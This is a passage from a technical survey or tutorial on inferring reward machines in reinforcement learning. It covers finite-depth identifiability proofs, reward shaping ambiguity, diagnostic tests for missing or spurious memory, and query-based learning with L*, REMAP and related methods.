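A prefix tree policy is an infinite table because histories can be arbitrarily long. Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite part of it is enough. Let |S| be the number of environment states and u_max an upper limit on the number of nodes in the true machine. If a learned machine with at most u_max nodes separates every negative example with label sequences of length up to |S| · u_max², it also separates every longer negative example.

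The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learned machine fails on a longer pair, σ and σ′. The expert acts differently in some state s after σ than after σ′, but the learned machine reaches the same node after both.
2. Run the environment, the true machine and the learned machine in parallel along a walk that produces σ. At each step, record the environment state and the two current nodes. There are at most |S| · u_max² such combinations.
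3. If the walk is longer than this, some combination occurs twice. Cut out the part between the two occurrences. The remaining walk is still possible, and it ends in the same environment state and at the same two nodes.
4. Repeat until the length is at most |S| · u_max², then do the same for σ′.
5. The shortened sequences reach the same true nodes as before, so the expert still acts differently in s. They also still reach a single node of the learned machine. They are therefore a negative example within the length limit that the learned machine fails to separate, which contradicts the assumption.

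The earlier limit of 432 steps for a walk that reveals an error in JIRP's coffee machine came from the same argument.

For the patrol task, the bound is 16 × 4², which gives the depth of 256 mentioned earlier, although depth 6 was enough. The bound allows for an environment in which the only informative walk passes through every combination. The version with a hallway needed depth 9, and its bound is 9 × 4² = 144. The bound doesn't depend on the labels, so Shehab and colleagues obtain the same formula when the learner must also infer them.

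In practice, a learner can list the machines that fit the data at a modest depth and stop if they are all renamings of one another. Shehab and colleagues note that this rule may be too strict, because the learner could also stop once all the remaining machines are policy-equivalent.

The proof covers only transitions. Policy equivalence also requires reward outputs that make the expert's behaviour optimal, and there may be no such outputs for the smallest machine that separates all the negative examples. Suppose a courier must take one of four lifts and has no other choices to make. Two lifts contain coffee and two contain tea. One lift of each kind goes to the office and the other to the lobby. The courier earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with coffee, and 0 otherwise.

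The courier favours the coffee lift to the office and is indifferent between the other three. No state shows different behaviour after different histories, so there are no negative examples and a one-node machine passes the test. But with one node, the gap between the rewards for the office and the lobby is the same whatever the drink. That gap must be 1 to explain the preference between the coffee lifts and 0 to explain the indifference between the tea lifts, so no rewards work. A two-node machine that remembers the coffee can explain both. The learner should therefore also add a node if it can't find suitable rewards for the current machine.

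### Reward shaping and memory

Rewards and behaviour can require different amounts of memory. Suppose a courier earns 1 for every visit to the office, with or without coffee, in an episode that never ends. A one-node machine describes this task. Suppose we then add a second node that records whether the courier has ever fetched coffee, and shape the reward as before by adding γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) at each step, where γ = 0.9 and Φ is 0 before the coffee and 1 after it.

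Steps before the coffee add nothing. Fetching the coffee adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and every later step adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Discounted to the moment of the fetch, the total is

0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

The courier therefore gains nothing from the detour for coffee. More generally, the added terms cancel along any endless walk except for −Φ at the starting node, so shaping changes the value of every action at node u by the same amount, −Φ(u). This leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

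The reward traces do change. An empty step followed by the office (`no`) earns rewards of 0 and 1, while coffee followed by the office (`co`) earns 0.9 and 0.9. The label `o` earns different rewards after the two histories, so a machine that fits the traces needs two nodes. One node is enough to explain the demonstrations, because the courier's behaviour never depends on the coffee. Shaping can also hide memory, because subtracting the same terms from the two-node machine's rewards leaves a reward that needs only one node.

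The cancellation depends on the episode continuing. If it stops nine steps after the fetch, 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) is left over, and a detour for coffee may be worthwhile. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode removes this effect.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, most of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave about the reward comes from shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity when the environment and discount factor are known and the reward depends on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, there is a second source of ambiguity. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), two such rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when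 they differ only by shaping and by changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same.

For example, suppose that only pressing a button can turn on a light, which is red or green with equal probability. A reward of 1 for red only, 1 for green only or 0.5 for either colour leads to the same behaviour. The reward for an impossible transition can be anything. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is again determined only up to shaping and changes to events that never occur under the expert's policy. For noisy rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proves that machines with the same average outputs have the same optimal policy, though traces could reveal differences in their output distributions.

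These results apply to reward machines once the product state replaces the environment state. The potential can then depend on both the cell and the node, but allowing only one output per node and label rules out many such potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, restricting the form of the reward limits shaping but usually doesn't eliminate it, and that what remains depends on how the environment's states are connected.

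Demonstrations cannot rule out a potential Φ that depends only on the node, because γΦ(δ(u, ℓ)) − Φ(u) is a function of the node u and the label ℓ, as the machine's outputs are. They therefore leave at least one free number per node, even if the learner knows every transition. The coffee machine has two nodes, so at least two degrees of freedom remain among its six outputs.

What can be inferred also depends on the expert's decision rule. In the task with weak and strong coffee, an expert who never makes mistakes always delivers strong coffee, whether it is worth 2 or 20. A noisy expert sometimes delivers weak coffee, and how often this happens indicates the difference in value. Skalse and Abate prove that in all but the most trivial environments, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. With a maximum-entropy expert and a correct model of its noise,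 the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, at least in the environment where the expert acted.

### The stack-avoid task

Shehab and colleagues give an example in which behaviour leaves part of the machine undetermined. A robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, which gives 60 states and 9 actions. Three arrangements are labelled a, b and d, and all the others are labelled I. If the robot builds a and then b without passing through d, it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 once and then 0 forever. The true machine has four nodes, for the start, "a built", success and failure.

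After success every action earns 1, and after failure every action earns 0. The robot's choices don't affect its reward in either case, so the maximum-entropy expert acts uniformly at random. When Shehab and colleagues allowed three nodes, the solver found a single machine, up to renaming, that merges success and failure. With four nodes, it found more than 1,000 at depth 8.

An early version of the paper attributes this number to ambiguity in the task, while the published version attributes it to insufficient depth. Insufficient depth can't explain the merged nodes. The learner has to put success and failure in different nodes only if there is a state where the expert acts differently after one than after the other. No such state exists at any depth, including the theorem's bound of 60 × 4² = 960. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only policy equivalence.

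Over 1,000 machines would remain even at unlimited depth. The behaviour shows three situations: before a, after a, and finished. A four-node machine fits if each node it can reach corresponds to just one of them. Suppose that the machine must be non-stuttering and that d ends the task both before and after a. Then 552 transition structures split "finished" into two nodes, 432 never reach the fourth node, and 42 split one of the other two situations. The total is 1,026, counting renamings separately. If d ends the task only after a, the total is 1,110.

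When Shehab and colleagues estimated the expert's behaviour from demonstrations, they found a different ambiguity, which more data could remove. The number of solutions fell from 40 with 100 demonstrations to 4 with 1,000, then stayed at 4 even with a million. These four solutions are two machines, each counted twice because its states can be named in two ways. One machine wrongly stays in the state "a built" after d. Comparing the robot's behaviour after the sequences a, I, a and a, I, d, I, a would rule this machine out. But the robot moves at random after d and seldom rebuilds a, so even a million demonstrations did not provide enough evidence.

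The three-node machine doesn't record whether the robot succeeded, so after the task ends it can't output 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can still represent the preference for success, because the transitions into the merged node have separate outputs. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from the completion of b onwards has a discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The three-node machine can instead give 10 once for b, 0.2 once for d, and 0 afterwards. The robot faces the same values at every decision before the end, so it behaves the same way.

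This is another case of shaping. Set Φ = 10 at the success node and 0 elsewhere. Reaching success then adds 9 and each later step subtracts 1, which turns the rewards 1, 1, 1, … into 10, 0, 0, …. The success and failure nodes now have identical outputs, so they can merge. Shehab and colleagues observe that the expert's later behaviour doesn't distinguish the sequence a, I, b from a, I, d, b, although the former is more desirable. The robot's choices before it finishes still show which one it prefers. But a designer who wants to use the machine to check whether a run succeeded would need the fourth node.

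### Changing the environment

Policy equivalence holds for a particular environment and discount factor. Skalse and Abate warn that their guarantee about ranking policies does not cover a reward learned in one environment and used in another. Shaping is harmless when only the layout changes. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. Other differences between policy-equivalent machines can have large effects when the environment changes.

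Suppose a moving walkway in one building carries anyone who reaches the coffee machine to the office in exactly three steps, whatever they do on the way. The episode ends at the office. The true reward machine is the usual two-node one for the coffee task. Another reward machine has one node and gives 0.9³ = 0.729 for reaching the coffee machine and nothing for reaching the office. With γ = 0.9, reaching the coffee machine is worth 0.729 under both. Every action on the walkway has the same result, so the expert acts at random there under both reward machines. The two are policy-equivalent, and a search for the smallest reward machine would select the one-node machine.

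With the walkway switched off, the best plan under the true reward machine is to carry the coffee to the office. Under the rival reward machine, the best plan is to keep stepping away from the coffee machine and back, collecting 0.729 each time, and never go to the office. Unlimited demonstrations from the original building could not have ruled out the rival, but a single reward trace would have, because the reward arrives at the office.

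Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. In the stack-avoid task, suppose the robot can reach d on its next step or b four steps later, and γ is now 0.5. b's reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which the four-step delay reduces to 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Reaching d is worth 0.2, so a robot that maximizes the true reward will choose d. The three-node machine still gives 10 for b, which is worth 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625 after the same delay, so a robot trained on it will choose b.

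## Finding missing and spurious memory

A learned reward machine can distinguish too few histories or too many, and it can fit the recorded rewards well despite either error. The common causes of these errors look different in the data, so finding them requires different tests.

### Memory that the rewards don't reveal

In the key, toilet and sofa task of Wu and colleagues, the smallest machine that predicts every reward does not record whether the agent has the key to the locked room. Before visiting the toilet, an agent in the corridor should fetch the key if it doesn't have it and go up through the door if it does. The observation and the machine's node are the same in both cases, so a policy that always picks the same action there never completes the task. A policy that picks at random eventually succeeds but wastes many moves.

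This error shows up when the same observation, node and action lead to different next observations. Here, going up from the corridor sometimes takes the agent into the locked room and sometimes leaves it in the corridor. If the environment is deterministic and the observations are reliable, a single such conflict proves that memory is missing. If the environment is random, the practitioner has to compare how often each outcome follows different histories.

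### Choosing a machine by its predictions

In 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. They compare three criteria on the cookie task described earlier, where the cookie appears at random in a blue or a green room:

- The smallest machine that predicts the rewards has one node and is useless as a memory.
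- The machine whose best policy earns the most reward needs only three nodes, for pressing the button, checking the blue room and then checking the green room. But comparing machines this way means finding the best policy for every candidate.
- The machine that predicts observations and rewards as well as the full history does needs four nodes: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room.

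They call a machine of the last kind perfect. If o is the current observation, u the node, a the action, o′ the next observation and r the reward, a perfect machine satisfies

Pr(o′, r | full history, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a)

for every history that any policy can produce. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can hold only finitely many different beliefs about the hidden state, because each belief can have its own node. The pair (o, u) then behaves like a fully observed state, so an optimal policy for it is also optimal in the original task.

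This criterion can require more memory than good behaviour does. An agent that always checks the blue room first, and eats any cookie it finds there, never needs the node for "cookie in the blue room". Similarly, if a hallway lamp alternates between on and off at every visit and is among the listed events, a perfect machine has to track it, even though the lamp doesn't affect the task.

### The objective and the search

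Estimating all these probabilities for every candidate machine would be slow, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore score machines on labels alone. Let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that ever follow label ℓ in the data while the machine is at node u. The search minimizes

Σ log |N(uₜ, ℓₜ)|

over all recorded steps, with an upper limit on the number of nodes. A step costs nothing if only one label ever follows, and the cost rises with the number of possibilities.

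In the cookie task, an agent leaving the hallway can enter the button room, or either of the other two rooms with or without a cookie. A one-node machine allows all five of these labels, so each departure adds a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61. The four-node machine allows only three when there is no cookie or when the cookie's room is known, which reduces the penalty to log 3 ≈ 1.10.

The objective contains no rewards. The method sets the reward outputs afterwards to the average recorded reward for each node and label. Leaving rewards out of the objective works in the cookie task because eating a cookie is itself an event. In the coffee task, having coffee doesn't change which events can come next, so recording it doesn't improve the objective. The search could return a one-node machine that outputs an average reward at the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the reward can always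 count as part of the observation, so listing "reward received" as an event would solve this.

Two exact solvers and two local searches were compared at minimizing the objective on 120 sets of problem data, with ten minutes for each. The local searches start from a random machine and repeatedly change whichever single transition lowers the objective most. The one that restarted whenever it got stuck found the best solution, or tied for it, on 85 of the 120 sets. The exact solvers did well on small datasets but fell behind on large ones.

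Their results also show how extra nodes can fit chance patterns. The table gives the lowest average cost that any of the four methods found with a limit of five nodes and with a limit of ten.

| Task | 1,000 steps: 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 1,000,000 steps: 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 12.6 | 6.5 | 26,462.6 | 26,461.7 |
| Symbol | 21.0 | 16.2 | 29,687.7 | 27,050.4 |
| Two keys | 6.9 | 3.5 | 24,397.0 | 23,352.9 |

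In the cookie task, the extra nodes cut the cost by almost half with 1,000 steps of data but by almost nothing with a million. Four nodes are enough for this task, so the gain on the small dataset came from spurious memory. In the other two tasks, part of the gain remains with a million steps, which suggests that they need more than five nodes. A practitioner can likewise check whether an extra node still helps as the dataset grows.

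To learn while acting, the method first fits a machine to 200,000 random steps. If a label later appears that is not in N(u, ℓ), the set of labels the machine allows next, the machine may be missing memory, so the method adds the trace and searches again. It keeps the new machine only if its objective value is lower.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this loop on three tasks: the cookie task, one where a symbol and sometimes an arrow show the agent where to go, and one where the agent must open two doors but can carry only one key at a time. Over 30 runs, the agents reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in the symbol task. Three methods with recurrent neural networks, and one that saw the last ten observations, made little progress on any task, although they received the same events as inputs. The published curves compare the best runs of these four methods with the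 new method's median, which favors the four.

The objective can miss useful memory, which they illustrate with an agent that a hidden force pulls downwards. The agent earns a reward for reaching a cookie, and pressing a button turns the force off, so the best plan is to press the button first. But the force changes only how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, not which events are possible, so adding a node to track it would not improve the objective. Comparing how often each raw observation occurs after different histories would reveal the missing memory.

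### A separate machine for transitions

Wu and colleagues infer a transition machine alongside the reward machine. It reads the same labels but outputs the next observation instead of a reward. The agent's state becomes (o, u, q), where q is the transition machine's node. In the key example, the reward machine needs two nodes for the toilet and the transition machine needs two for the key. Of the four combinations, "toilet reached, no key" never occurs because the toilet is behind the locked door.

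One machine with three nodes could store the same information, but using two makes the learning objective simple, which is to find the smallest machine that correctly predicts each output. DB-RPNI, the state-merging algorithm described earlier, can fit both. Keeping the machines separate also lets the designer see which memory the task requires and which the environment requires.

The approach assumes a deterministic environment, so it could not handle the cookie task, where no machine can predict which room a random cookie will appear in. The older objective handles this by listing the possible labels instead of predicting one. Wu and colleagues did not run the older method for comparison, saying that its speed and quality depend on how the user tunes the search. A transition machine must also predict irrelevant observations, so it would track the hallway lamp.

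### Hidden state that looks like a history-dependent reward

Hidden features of the environment can also give a reward machine too much memory. Wu and colleagues change the key example so that the agent earns its reward for entering the locked room. The past affects only whether the door opens, and once the agent is through, it gets the reward whatever happened before. But going up from the corridor earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the reward seems to depend on the past.

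This confusion depends partly on how the machine is defined. In their version, the reward depends on the node, the current observation and the action, but not on where the move ends. A machine that reads the label of the completed transition, as in the coffee example, could reward the arrival directly and would need only one node.

They correct this by fitting the transition machine first and adding its node to each observation before fitting the reward machine. "In the corridor with the key" and "in the corridor without the key" then become different observations, so the reward no longer seems to depend on history.

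Wu and colleagues tested the correction on a randomly generated 25 by 25 grid. A hidden transition machine with seven nodes determined which of the labelled cells the agent could enter, and a reward machine with three nodes set the rewards. An agent acting at random produced traces averaging about 225 steps. They also tested two ways of simplifying the data. One removes observation-action pairs that always give the same output, and the other removes labels known to leave the node unchanged, such as "no event".

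| Version | Reward-machine nodes from 1,000 traces | From 10,000 traces | Time for 1,000 traces | For 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2 | 2 | 412 s | 4,175 s |
| Without the transition node in the observation | 218 | 15 | 26,977 s | 4,253 s |
| Without removing constant outputs | 2 | 2 | 3,176 s | 30,396 s |
| Without removing neutral labels | none | 2 | over 48 hours | 65,728 s |

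With the correction, the algorithm inferred two nodes from each dataset. The machine that generated the rewards had a third node. The algorithm probably missed it because that node marked the end of the task, after which there is nothing left to predict. An ordinary Q-learning agent reached the optimal policy using the two inferred machines as its memory.

Without the correction, less data produced a much larger machine. State merging can cause this because, with few traces, nothing rules out a wrong early merge, and the algorithm then has to add nodes to account for the contradictions that follow. A search for the smallest consistent machine would not produce a larger machine from fewer traces, since removing traces only removes constraints. A machine that shrinks as data are added is therefore a sign of wrong merges.

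The direct test for hidden state is to fit the reward machine twice, once with the transition node in the observation and once without it. Any reward machine nodes that disappear when the transition node is included were recording the environment rather than the task.

### Unreliable event detectors

A false detection can make identical histories look different, or different histories look the same. An algorithm that must reproduce every trace may then add nodes to explain the errors. Typical signs are that the machine keeps growing as traces accumulate and that some nodes are reached by only a few traces.

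Parac and colleagues designed Prob-IRM for this problem. This method, described earlier, weighs a machine's complexity against penalties for unexplained traces. For each recorded trace, it samples ten possible label sequences according to how likely each event is given the sensor readings. Leaving a frequently sampled sequence unexplained carries a larger penalty, so explaining likely sequences takes priority. The method also gives more weight to rare outcomes. In the coffee task, an agent acting at random fails far more often than it succeeds, so without this adjustment the first machine recorded only that stepping on decorations is bad.

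The total penalty controls the balance between the two kinds of error. In the task of delivering coffee and mail, totals of 100 or 200 produced machines too small to solve the task reliably. Larger totals improved the average result but made it more variable. Parac and colleagues chose 3,200, the smallest value at which the solver consistently found a solution within an hour.

When the agent acts, it can't be sure which node it is at, so it keeps a probability b(u) for each node. After each step, the new probability of node u′ is

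b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(ℓ),

where the sum covers every node u and label ℓ that lead to u′. Suppose the coffee sensor fires when the agent reaches the machine, and the chance that there really is coffee in that cell is 65%. The probability of "coffee in hand" rises from almost 0 to 0.65. If the agent stays in the cell and the sensor fires twice more, it rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. This is too confident, because all three readings come from the same cell and the update treats them as independent. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

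They tested the method on three office tasks and on three tasks where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. In the main experiments, they varied the reliability of the sensor for the first required event, so that its detections were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. They compared the method with a handwritten machine and with recurrent PPO, a standard learning algorithm that stores the history in a recurrent neural network.

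| Task | Prob-IRM compared with the handwritten machine | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee; coffee and mail | Similar final performance at all noise levels | Never solved consistently |
| Four locations in order | Similar at 1 and 0.9; worse at 0.8 | Not solved |
| Three balls (two tasks) | Similar at all noise levels | Learned more slowly |
| Four balls in order | Solved at all noise levels | No progress |

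The reward machine methods also used reward shaping, which the recurrent network did not. Shaping probably does not explain the gap on the coffee task, since Prob-IRM reached a similar final performance without shaping, though more slowly. The recurrent network was small, with at most 32 memory units, so the results are weak evidence about larger networks.

When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all unreliable, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. Under the handwritten machine, each step added a small probability that the agent had already succeeded, and these probabilities built up until some episodes ended too early. They built up more slowly under the learned machine. A node that looks spurious compared with the true task may therefore be useful when the sensors are noisy.

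### Events that always occur together

If a relevant event and an irrelevant one always occur together in the data, which one matters can't be determined from that data. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has the same problem. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named it causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings can predict braking from the light, because a driver who is already braking usually continues to brake. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. In their experiments, giving the learner more information, such as the expert's previous action, could make its policy worse.

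Tien and colleagues later found similar failures in rewards learned from preferences, where a person chooses the better of two recorded behaviours. The learned rewards predicted new preferences from the same source almost perfectly, but agents trained to maximize them behaved badly. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and hidden state all made the problem worse.

These studies used neural networks, so their findings only partly apply to reward machines. A machine reads only the listed events, so it can't rely on the expert's previous action unless the labels include it. Hyde and Santos use raw transitions as labels, which brings that risk back. A machine is also easier to inspect, because a suspicious dependence appears as a particular transition between nodes.

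A preference for small machines can lead to causal confusion rather than prevent it. Suppose a courier earns a reward for bringing both coffee and mail to the office, and always checks a notice board after collecting both. The correct machine needs four nodes, since the courier can collect the two items in either order. A machine that records only the visit to the notice board needs only two nodes and fits every trace. A search for the smallest machine would choose it, just as the network relied on the brake light.

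An agent that learns by trial and error can correct such mistakes. In Hyde and Santos's office experiments, rewards varied widely during the first 20,000 episodes. They attribute this to machines that had picked up the wrong pattern in the history. The agent behaved so poorly with these machines that it soon recorded traces contradicting them. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can't correct itself this way. De Haan and colleagues therefore proposed testing different subsets of the inputs by acting in the environment or asking the expert.

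Correlated events can also cause missing memory, as in the building where the only corridor to the office passes the coffee machine. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method and suggest looking for event sequences that the machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and treating these as failures. Here, the sequence would be *office* without *coffee*, and rejecting it would force the machine to record the coffee. But if the agent also has to pass a reception desk, the same rule would force the machine to record that too, which would be spurious memory if the task doesn't require it.

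### Tests, in order

A practitioner can run these checks in order, starting with the least demanding. The first four need only the recorded data and a way to refit the machine, while the last needs access to the environment or a simulator. The table shows which of four faulty machines each check would detect.

| Test | Coffee missing because the only corridor passes the machine | Key missing from the reward machine | Mail recorded instead of coffee because they always occur together | Extra node due to one mislabelled trace |
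|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out traces | no | only if the test checks observations | no | sometimes |
| Refitting on resamples | no | no | not reliably | yes |
| Listing all minimal machines | no | no | yes | no |
| Merging or splitting a node | no | yes | no | yes |
| Altering one past event | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the history is repeatable |

Testing on held-out traces means fitting the machine to some traces and checking its predictions on the rest. These predictions should include next observations as well as rewards or, for demonstrations, the expert's actions. It is best to hold out whole traces, and if possible whole buildings or days, because steps from the same trace are too similar. If 1% of traces would contradict the machine, about 300 held-out traces give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not whether memory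 is missing or spurious. Passing the test shows only that the machine works for the kind of behaviour already in the data.

Refitting the machine on resampled traces shows how much it depends on a few of them. Each new dataset is the same size as the original, and its traces are drawn at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed. After a hundred or so fits, one can count how often each pair of histories leads to different nodes. (Node names can't be compared because they may change between fits.) Each resample has about a 37% chance of leaving out any given trace, so a distinction that rests on a single trace disappears in roughly that share of the fits. An unstable distinction may still be real. In the recharging task described earlier, few demonstrations showed what being wet changes, so a correct node for it would also have appeared in only some of the fits.

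A SAT solver can then list every machine of the smallest workable size. The next step is to remove machines that differ only in their node names and look for histories that the rest treat differently. If coffee and mail always occur together, the list contains a machine for each. Even if the list has only one machine, that machine may be wrong. In the building with a single corridor, the one-node machine is the only minimal solution. A list of machines with one more node would include the correct one, but usually along with many wrong ones.

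The next test merges one pair of nodes at a time, along with any others that must merge as a result, and counts the traces that the new machine contradicts. If there are none, those traces don't require the distinction between the two nodes. In a minimal machine, every merge contradicts at least one trace, so the size of the count matters. A node that only one trace supports is worth checking, but a few labelling errors are unlikely to produce one that hundreds support. This test can't detect every wrong machine. For instance, every merge in the three-node machine that counted idle steps contradicts a trace, although a smaller machine fits the same traces.

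To find missing memory, a practitioner can split the histories that lead to one node by whether some past event occurred, then compare what follows. Splitting the "toilet not yet reached" node by whether the agent has the key shows that the result of going up from the corridor depends on the key. With random outcomes, some splits will look important by chance. A practitioner who tries 20 irrelevant events at a 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. Retraining the agent after each change is also worthwhile, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that the memory was unnecessary, as the recharging task showed.

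The last test changes one past event and keeps everything else the same. For coffee and mail, the agent would visit the office after collecting only coffee, only mail, both and neither. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the reward depends on coffee but not on mail. In the building with one corridor, the designer could switch off the coffee machine and send the agent past it to the office. Editing the labels in a recorded trace shows only how the reward machine responds to the event, not how the task does, so it can't replace this test.

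Changing one event at a time can miss events that substitute for each other. If coffee from either of two machines is enough and the agent visited both, removing one visit doesn't change the reward, so the test has to remove both together. Sometimes it is also impossible to change one event and keep everything else the same. Without the key the agent can't reach the toilet, so an ordinary run can't show whether the final reward depends on the key or only on the toilet visit. A simulator could settle this by placing the agent beyond the locked door without the key.

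## Choosing queries that separate rival machines

More data helps only if the remaining machines make different predictions about it. A practitioner who can request particular data should therefore look for cases where their predictions differ.

The two-node coffee machine and its rival from the JIRP example both fit the traces cnno → 0001 and no → 00. The rival gives a reward for reaching the office after an even number of empty steps. A breadth-first search finds the shortest label sequence on which the two machines disagree. It starts both at their initial nodes and checks whether any label earns different rewards there. If none does, it moves on to the pairs of nodes one label away. Because each machine has two nodes, there are only four possible pairs. Here the search stops at the first pair, because the label `o` earns 0 from the coffee machine and 1 from its rival.

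A teacher who knows the task can say which is right. An agent can't find out by walking, since the office is two moves from its starting cell. For an agent, the search has to track the cell as well as the two nodes, so that it returns only walks the agent can take. One such walk is `nnnno`, which includes a wasted move and contradicted the rival earlier.

The best yes/no questions divide the candidates evenly. If each answer eliminated half of the roughly 17 million transition structures possible with four nodes and three labels, 24 questions would be enough.

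### The L* algorithm

Angluin's query scheme, L*, needs no list of candidates. It builds the machine from an observation table, in which each row is a sequence of labels and each column is a continuation. The entry is the reward for the last label when the two are joined, and the learner gets it with a membership query. If the coffee task continues after each delivery, the finished table is:

| Labels so far | then c | then n | then o |
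|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| co | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner starts with the first four rows. The row for c differs from the row for the empty sequence, so the two histories need different nodes. The learner gives c its own node and adds the rows cc, cn and co to find where that node's transitions lead. Each new row matches one that already has a node, so the learner can construct the machine. For example, co has the same row as the empty sequence, so a delivery returns the machine to its initial node.

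The learner then makes an equivalence query, and the teacher confirms the machine. Suppose instead that the agent must bring the office two cups of coffee, fetched on separate visits. The first four rows then contain only 0s, and the learner proposes a one-node machine that never gives a reward. The teacher returns the counterexample cco → 001, and the learner adds this sequence and its prefixes to the histories that can define nodes. The empty sequence and c still have identical rows, but adding one more coffee to each leads to different rows, because reaching the office earns 0 after c and 1 after cc. The two histories therefore can't share a node, so the learner adds the column `co`, which contains 0 for the empty sequence and 1 for c. The table now shows three nodes.

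Each counterexample adds at least one node, so learning a machine with n nodes takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) puts the number of membership queries on the order of |L|n² + n log m, where |L| is the number of labels and m is the length of the longest counterexample. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that L* returns the minimal automaton in polynomial time. Finding the smallest machine for a fixed set of traces is NP-hard, but L* can choose its traces. Having many labels is still a problem. With ten yes/no events, a table laid out like the one above would need more than a million entries before the learner could propose its first machine.

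### Getting answers from the environment

In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin use the environment as the teacher. Their agent knows how its actions change the environment but doesn't know the rewards, and it can return to the start at any time. To answer a membership query, it plans a route to the first requested event, then to the next, and records the rewards. To answer an equivalence query, it acts as if the proposed machine were correct until a reward contradicts the machine.

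If the environment can't produce a requested sequence, the agent can enter any reward in the table, because it will never need that entry when it acts. A possible sequence may be hard to produce when actions have random results. If the best plan succeeds with probability α, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, find the best plan by adding a counter to the environment state that tracks how much of the sequence has occurred. The agent starts again as soon as a wrong label appears. They can also compute the plan that takes the fewest steps on average, including restarts.

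The number of attempts needed to produce a sequence grows quickly with its length. In a grid world that Gaon and Brafman used, the robot moves in the intended direction 60% of the time. A given sequence of ten moves therefore succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, and the robot needs about 490 attempts for a 95% chance of completing it at least once. L* performed much better than state merging in their test on choosing levers in the right order, where the agent can produce any sequence it chooses. State merging did much better on a grid-world task that rewarded the robot for picking fruit only after it had cleaned up every stain. L* made little progress on that task and built a large machine that fitted one particular map. It did find the optimal policy in the grid world when the reward depended only on the robot's last two moves.

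Rens and Raskin avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that an empty step never changes the node. To answer a query about `co`, their agent can take any route to the coffee machine and then to the office, as long as it triggers no other event on the way. A slip usually only delays the agent. The assumption rules out tasks such as the self-driving example, where the length of a stop matters.

They tested the method on a treasure hunt in which the agent has to find a map, buy equipment or hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it. The agent's actions failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time. The method inferred the correct machine in all ten trials at each failure rate, after an average of 240 to 340 attempts at membership queries. These results don't show how much acting the queries required, because the agent's score left out the actions it took to answer them.

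### Asking a demonstrator

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines L* with inverse reinforcement learning. The learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, and a demonstrator tries it and reports whether the environment registered the task as complete. If so, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of that sequence. L* builds an automaton from the answers. A neural network then learns rewards from the demonstrations, with the automaton's current node as one of its inputs. If the resulting policy completes the task too rarely, the algorithm searches simulated runs for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round.

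In the hardest test, an aerial vehicle had to visit four kinds of region in order and then return to the first kind, and any deviation meant failure. One intermediate automaton accepted the correct route but also accepted routes that went wrong and then started again. The algorithm inferred the correct automaton within three rounds. On ten new maps, its policy succeeded 96% of the time. A version that tracked only which kinds of region it had visited succeeded 11% of the time, since it could not represent the return visit. On an easier task without repeated visits, the two succeeded 95% and 93% of the time.

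The method infers the task from both behaviour and the environment's yes/no answer, which is in effect a reward at the end of each run. The automaton depends entirely on that answer.

### Asking for preferences

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to give each a number, so *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces membership queries with preference queries. Its algorithm, REMAP, fills the observation table with unknowns and asks which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good.

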